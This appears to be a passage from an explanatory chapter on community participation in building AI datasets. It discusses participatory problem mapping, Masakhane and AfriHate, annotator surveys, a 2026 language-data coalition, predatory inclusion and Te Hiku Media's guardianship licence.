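| Being consulted | Comment on a plan or a draft | Nothing, unless the makers agree |
| Supplying data or labels | Send in examples of abuse or label posts | Single items, but not the questions or categories |
| Designing the task | Help to decide what counts as abuse and how to test for it | The definition, the labels and the tests |
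| Owning the result | Control the data or the finished system | Who may use it, for what purpose, and whether it exists at all |

A project can combine different degrees of participation. For example, Dalit annotators may label thousands of posts without anyone asking them whether "quotawala" belongs on the list of insults. Greater participation takes more of people's time, and some will reasonably prefer an hour of paid labelling to a year of meetings.

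### Mapping a problem with the people who live with it

Community-based system dynamics is a method for the third degree, designing the task. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, propose it for AI projects. Participants draw what they believe causes what, and a computer then shows what would follow if they were right. Using a simplified system of lending based on credit scores, it works like this:

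1. **Choose the problem.** People who live with the problem meet the developers and agree on what they want to explain, such as why one neighbourhood gets so few loans. They also learn the method, so that they can use it later without the developers.
2. **Draw the causes.** Participants connect causes and effects with arrows. A plus sign means that two things rise and fall together, and a minus sign means that one falls as the other rises. Payments raise a group's average credit score (+), defaults lower it (−), and a higher score brings more loans (+). More loans lead to more payments, which closes the loop.
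3. **Separate stocks from flows.** A stock is something that builds up, such as the number of borrowers. Flows add to it or drain it. Next year's borrowers are this year's borrowers, plus people who receive loans, minus those who pay them off and those who default.
4. **Simulate.** Participants put numbers on the arrows, run the model over several years and compare the result with what they have seen happen.
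5. **Decide what to do.** They try out changes in the model, and work out which data a program would need, or whether a program would help at all.

An invented simulation shows why the loop matters. Two groups repay their loans equally reliably, but one starts with an average score of 600 and the other with 550. Each year, lenders make each group one loan for every point its average is above 500, and every ten loans raise that average by one point. Each group's lead over 500 therefore grows by 10% a year. After ten years the averages are about 759 and 630, so the gap has grown from 50 points to about 130, although the groups behaved the same way throughout. A program trained on data from the tenth year would probably rate the second group as less reliable.

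Participants may also know about causes that developers have missed. A tenant might point out that she has paid her rent on time for 15 years but that this doesn't count towards her score. The developers could then look for rent records instead of relying on the score as the team at CarCorp did.

Martin and colleagues argue that the American health care program that used cost as a measure of illness might have avoided its mistake if Black patients had helped define the task. This is plausible, but nobody can rerun the project to check. The successes they cite come from other fields, such as maternal health and food supply, and they report no trial in an AI project.

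*Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (2023) describes an attempt to apply the method to medical algorithms. The project grew out of a workshop at the Data for Black Lives conference in January 2019, where ten community facilitators led 70 participants in mapping the racial wealth gap. Some of them later held monthly calls and chose racial bias in health care algorithms as their subject. The modelling ran from September 2019 to January 2020. People who attend such a conference already care about data, so they may not know what a typical patient knows.

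The method has two further limits. A diagram records participants' beliefs about causes, which can be wrong, so the model still needs checking against data. A company can also learn from the exercise that cost is a poor measure of illness but still use it because it already has the billing records.

### Masakhane and *AfriHate*

Masakhane is a network of researchers and volunteers who build language technology for African languages, mostly their own. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), its members presented translation systems for more than 30 languages. Some contributors had no formal training in the field. They gathered texts and trained systems, and speakers judged the translations for about a third of the languages.

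Much of the text came from publications by the Jehovah's Witnesses, because little else existed in so many African languages. A system trained on it may handle sermons well but conversations at a market badly. The network could decide which systems to build, but it couldn't make up for the missing text. It has since produced other resources, including *MasakhaNER* (2021), a dataset for finding names in African-language text. The paper introducing it lists 61 authors, so people who would be anonymous annotators elsewhere can get credit for their work.

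*AfriHate* applied a similar approach to hate speech in 15 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Somali, Swahili and Zulu. Many of its 27 authors work at African universities. To find search words, they asked native speakers for insults, then had social media influencers ask their followers for more through an anonymous form. This reached people from more varied backgrounds than a research team could.

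Local knowledge mattered from the start. In northern Nigeria "aboki" means "friend", but in the south it can be an insult, so a search for the word returned many harmless tweets. For languages where this happened often, annotators first picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive, and others then labelled them. A native speaker oversaw quality for each language. Crowdwork sites had too few speakers of these languages, so the researchers recruited and trained annotators themselves and paid them more than the minimum wage.

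Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. These figures are higher than the 0.45 for the Wikipedia comments, but they come from a more generous measure, which assumes that annotators who guess would choose each label equally often. In the Twi dataset, 84% of the tweets were labelled abusive. Annotators who guessed in the same proportions as the final labels would agree on about 72% of tweets and score about 0.58, which makes the reported 0.75 less impressive. The figures show that annotators were fairly consistent, but they can't show whether people who know the local context label better than outsiders, because no outsiders labelled the same tweets.

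The best classifier, trained on all the languages together, averaged 78 out of 100. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, averaged about 72 after seeing 20 examples. Some individual scores were much lower. In one test on Yorùbá, the multilingual classifier scored 84 on abusive tweets but 12 on hateful ones, probably because the dataset contained only 150 hateful Yorùbá tweets. GPT-4o scored 53 on the hateful tweets. Involving speakers produced a sound dataset, but for some languages it still contained too little hate speech to train a reliable detector.

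The researchers published each annotator's answers. They asked that nobody use a classifier built on the data to remove posts automatically, and that fluent speakers check the classifier's output. These requests are not binding, and a platform that ignored them might never be found out.

### What gets in the way in ordinary projects

Work on smaller languages often depends on goodwill. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 researchers and annotators who together had worked on more than 70 such languages. Asked what was wrong with existing resources, 78% mentioned a lack of data, 58% said the data did not represent the language well, and 54% said the tools did not meet users' needs.

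More than two-thirds of respondents had at least once worked without proper credit, whether pay or authorship. Since crowdwork sites have few speakers of these languages, researchers turn to personal contacts and online communities, where no clear standards protect contributors. Some junior researchers had joined projects because someone told them it would be prestigious. Others heard that helping speakers of their language should be reward enough, and some received company merchandise for months of work. Of those who had spent between a day and more than a month on annotation, 40% reported bad experiences.

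People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the shares could be too high for the field as a whole. Most respondents were researchers, who can more easily demand credit than a farmer who records sentences for an afternoon. Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend contracts, fair pay and an agreement about authorship before the work starts.

In companies, the obstacles begin earlier. Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Data Equity*, surveyed 47 people in the United States who produce language datasets and held a discussion with five. Of the 47, 28 considered involving people from varied backgrounds in the work, and 18 of those described how. About 84% thought it at least fairly feasible to bring outside communities into labelling. Most were therefore not opposed to the idea, but several things stood in the way:

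- **Timing.** One respondent had never involved a community because the data had usually been collected already. At that stage people can label or comment, but they can't change the task.
- **Cost.** One participant said that a company first looks for the most data at the lowest cost, and considers diversity afterwards.
- **Short contracts and deadlines.** Temporary workers have little reason to raise difficult problems. A former annotator said that meeting deadlines had mattered more than quality.
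- **Low status.** Employers treat annotation as unskilled work that anyone could do, which makes it hard to argue for paying people for local knowledge.
- **Job descriptions.** Seventeen of the 47 said that considering people's social backgrounds was not applicable to their role.

The researchers recruited partly through their own networks, and the sample was young, with an average age of 29. Twenty of the 47 respondents were Black. A typical team may well be less interested in involving communities than these respondents. The survey relied on what respondents said about their work, and the researchers did not examine the datasets.

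### A coalition of 60 organisations

Money and coordination could remove some of these obstacles. On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations set a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI models serve poorly to use AI in their own language and voice. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane, the World Bank, UNICEF and a Senegalese ministry.

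The Gates Foundation's joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets out plans to build shared language data under open licences, measure progress with common tests, turn the data into tools that any developer can use, and protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty. Data sovereignty means that a community decides who may collect and use data about it. The statement also promises investment in local ownership and research so that communities can lead.

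The partners announced the coalition before settling its structure and governance, which they are to work out over the following year. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, and that the foundation may press partners to fill larger gaps. The joint statement doesn't specify who will settle disputes, how many seats communities will have, or how well a tool must work before speakers of its language count towards the 3.4 billion. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), one of the signatories, wrote that scale matters only if follow-through matches it, and asked developers to test their systems on smaller languages.

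The promises of openness and sovereignty may conflict. An open licence generally lets anyone use the data, including for purposes its speakers dislike, while sovereignty lets speakers refuse. Once thousands of developers have copied a set of recordings, a community that changes its mind can't realistically get them back. Copies of DukeMTMC, the surveillance footage from a university campus, kept circulating in the same way. The statement limits openness to "non-proprietary" data, which might let communities keep control of some material, but it doesn't specify who decides which data is non-proprietary.

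### How inclusion can do harm

Developers often gather data without asking the people it comes from. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the data-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective, told Pollard that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on language taken from the internet. Copying every available page in Māori or Wolof makes a dataset more inclusive, but the writers have no say, and some of the texts may be sacred or private to a community. Ousidhoum and colleagues object that people working on smaller languages often take whatever text is available without considering whether it is appropriate to use.

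Inclusion can also make people easier to find. Bergman and colleagues point out that being in a dataset usually means someone has watched or recorded you. A system that understands a minority language can advise farmers about their crops, but it can also transcribe its speakers' phone calls for a hostile government. Labels that record which users are Dalits would help researchers detect caste bias, but if they leaked, they would give abusers a list of targets. Better data makes a system more accurate for harmful uses as well as helpful ones, so if people object to the use itself, adding their data makes things worse.

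Labelling can harm the people who do it. The Berkeley hate speech data relied on low-paid crowdworkers, and some contributors to datasets in smaller languages earned nothing. Labellers from targeted groups may also spend their time reading abuse about themselves. Dalal (2024), in *Provocation*, notes that many projects meant to improve how AI portrays marginalised groups show participants demeaning AI-generated material.

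Participants may then gain nothing from the result. Suppose disabled people spend a day explaining what is wrong with an image generator's pictures of disability. They benefit only if the company changes the model and other people then use it to make better pictures, and they control neither of these things. As Dalal points out, their expertise has passed to the model's owner, often with no arrangement that gives them a lasting say in it.

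Some participation changes nothing because it comes after the decisions have been made. A platform might fix its definition of hate, then invite Dalit activists to a workshop, photograph them for its annual report and keep the definition. Such a workshop is publicity if the platform would have kept the definition even over the objections of everyone in the room.

### Predatory inclusion

Researchers in the United States use the term "predatory inclusion" for access on terms that destroy its benefits. The sociologists Louise Seamster and Raphaël Charron-Chénier applied it to student debt in 2017. Lenders could describe their loans as inclusion because they opened universities to many Black Americans whom lenders and colleges had previously shut out, but the debts cancelled much of the gain.

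*Queer In AI* (2023), a case study of an organisation of LGBTQ people who work in AI, warns that technical approaches to fairness can include marginalised communities only in predatory ways. An example with datasets would be a deal in which a community that AI had ignored gets a tool in its language, but in return gives a company its recordings permanently, labels them for little or no pay, and then pays a subscription to use the tool. The harm is easy to overlook because the community does gain something.

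The term can be applied too broadly. A company that profits from a speech recogniser isn't predatory if it asked permission, paid fairly and built something that speakers find useful. Whether a deal is predatory depends on whether people could refuse, what they gave up and what they got in return.

*Queer In AI* also asks whether marginalised people should help design systems when the makers put profit ahead of their safety. Improving the data for a facial recognition system that identifies protesters, for example, would not change the system's purpose, so refusing to help may do more good.

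### Presence is not representation

"Representation" can mean depicting people, as a photograph does, or acting for them, as a member of parliament does, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Datasets represent people only in the first sense. People whose posts are in a dataset usually can't take anything out of it, whereas voters can remove a member of parliament who ignores them.

A group can be over-represented in a system's data and still have no part in decisions about the system. Bergman and colleagues give the example of predictive policing programs, which use police records to forecast crime. These programs contain a disproportionate amount of data about African American communities, but those communities have little power over how the programs are designed and tested. Adding more records would not help them, and they might instead want to change what the programs predict or stop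 the police from using them.

Even a well-designed test set mainly benefits whoever owns the product. Bergman and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, still think such sets are worth building because they reveal failures before release. The word "bicha" means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. A hate speech detector tested only on Brazilian posts could score well and still wrongly flag posts from Lisbon about queues. Testing it on Portuguese examples would expose the error, but wouldn't give people in Portugal a say in how to fix it.

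### Setting terms and refusing

In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record sentences, and about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system and declined to hand them to outside companies. Under its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, Te Hiku looks after the data on behalf of the people it came from, and anyone else needs permission to use it.

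This belongs to the highest of the four degrees, and it worked because Te Hiku had listeners who trusted it, a radio archive and technical staff, which most communities lack. Mozilla Data Collective demands less of communities, which can upload language data to its platform on their own terms without building their own systems.

Both approaches are limited because a community can refuse access only to data it controls. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on internet audio that included Māori, and Te Hiku's staff criticised this. If scraping is free and permission takes months, developers who ask first are at a disadvantage. Individual licences are unlikely to change that without laws or contracts that bind developers who don't ask.

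Communities can also agree to some uses and not others. Bergman and colleagues note that people may accept data collection by someone they trust, for a purpose they support and under strict conditions. For example, a group could let a platform test its hate speech detector on a collection of coded insults, but forbid the platform to train on the insults or keep a copy. The platform would learn how much abuse its detector misses, and the group would keep control of the collection.

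### The cost of being left out

Staying out of a dataset often doesn't protect a community, although people who stress these harms sometimes write as if it did. Toxicity filters that made errors on African American English were still used on posts written in it. Withholding data protects a community from a system only if nobody uses the system on that community.

Tools that don't work also harm people who need them. Pollard reports that the Gates Foundation gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken. A model with poor language data could translate this into English as saying she has thrown away water, and a nurse relying on the translation might not realise that labour had begun. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic acknowledged that the company's products lag in many African languages. A dataset that takes ten years to negotiate properly may come too late to help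 patients like this woman.

This is a strong reason to collect the data, but it doesn't justify every way of collecting it. *AfriHate* paid its annotators, and Te Hiku gathered its recordings in ten days by asking people to contribute. The decision is harder when asking would prevent the work, as with a language whose few remaining speakers disagree about sharing it. Urgency is a stronger reason when the tool is for emergencies and the speakers want it than when a company just wants to add another language to those it supports.

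The argument also depends on people wanting the tool. More than half of the people surveyed by Ousidhoum and colleagues said that existing tools didn't match users' needs, and the researchers warn outsiders against prescribing what a language community should have. Asking first may show that speakers want a good keyboard or a spelling checker, either of which needs far less data than a chatbot.

### Who may speak for a community

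Developers who consult communities have to decide whom to include. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) describes a dataset built with people from targeted groups in several countries. It acknowledges that each country had only a close circle of annotators, so other marginalised groups there may be missing. For seven of the 15 languages in *AfriHate*, just three people per language labelled all the data. If all three Hausa annotators came from one city, their judgments would still stand in for those of tens of millions of speakers.

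Outsiders also define communities badly, and a panel can't represent a group that isn't a real community. Ousidhoum and colleagues criticise the "African-Islamic" category from the World Values Survey, which Santy and colleagues used in *NLPositionality*, because it includes countries with Christian majorities, such as Ethiopia and Rwanda. They also object to projects that treat the Arabic of all North Africa as one variety.

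Even with sensible boundaries, people can mean different things by a representative panel. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish three ideas of diversity. Take a society in which one dominant group makes up 40% of the population and three smaller groups 20% each, and a panel with 20 seats:

- **Balanced.** Each group gets five seats, so that the panel hears every perspective equally.
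- **Proportional.** The dominant group gets eight seats and the others four each, as in an election.
- **Corrective.** A group that others have long kept out of decisions gets more seats than its numbers suggest, perhaps eight, and the dominant group gets fewer.

A proportional panel suits a decision that affects everyone alike. But if the question is whether a post insults Dalits, a proportional panel would let people who never face the insult outvote those who do, just as majority voting does among annotators.

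Members of a group can disagree with one another, whoever is chosen to represent them. Some older members may want a reclaimed slur blocked, while younger ones use it among friends. An organisation that claims to speak for a community may also leave out women, the poorest members or people who distrust the organisation. Developers can lessen these problems by consulting several organisations, publishing who took part and recording where they disagreed.

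They can also separate two kinds of permission. A community organisation might decide whether anyone may collect recordings of a language, while each speaker decides whether to contribute and can later withdraw. A speaker could refuse even if the organisation had agreed. But a speaker who wants to share recordings when the organisation has refused would have to wait or go elsewhere. People who value individual freedom will disagree with those who see a language as shared property about whether that is fair.
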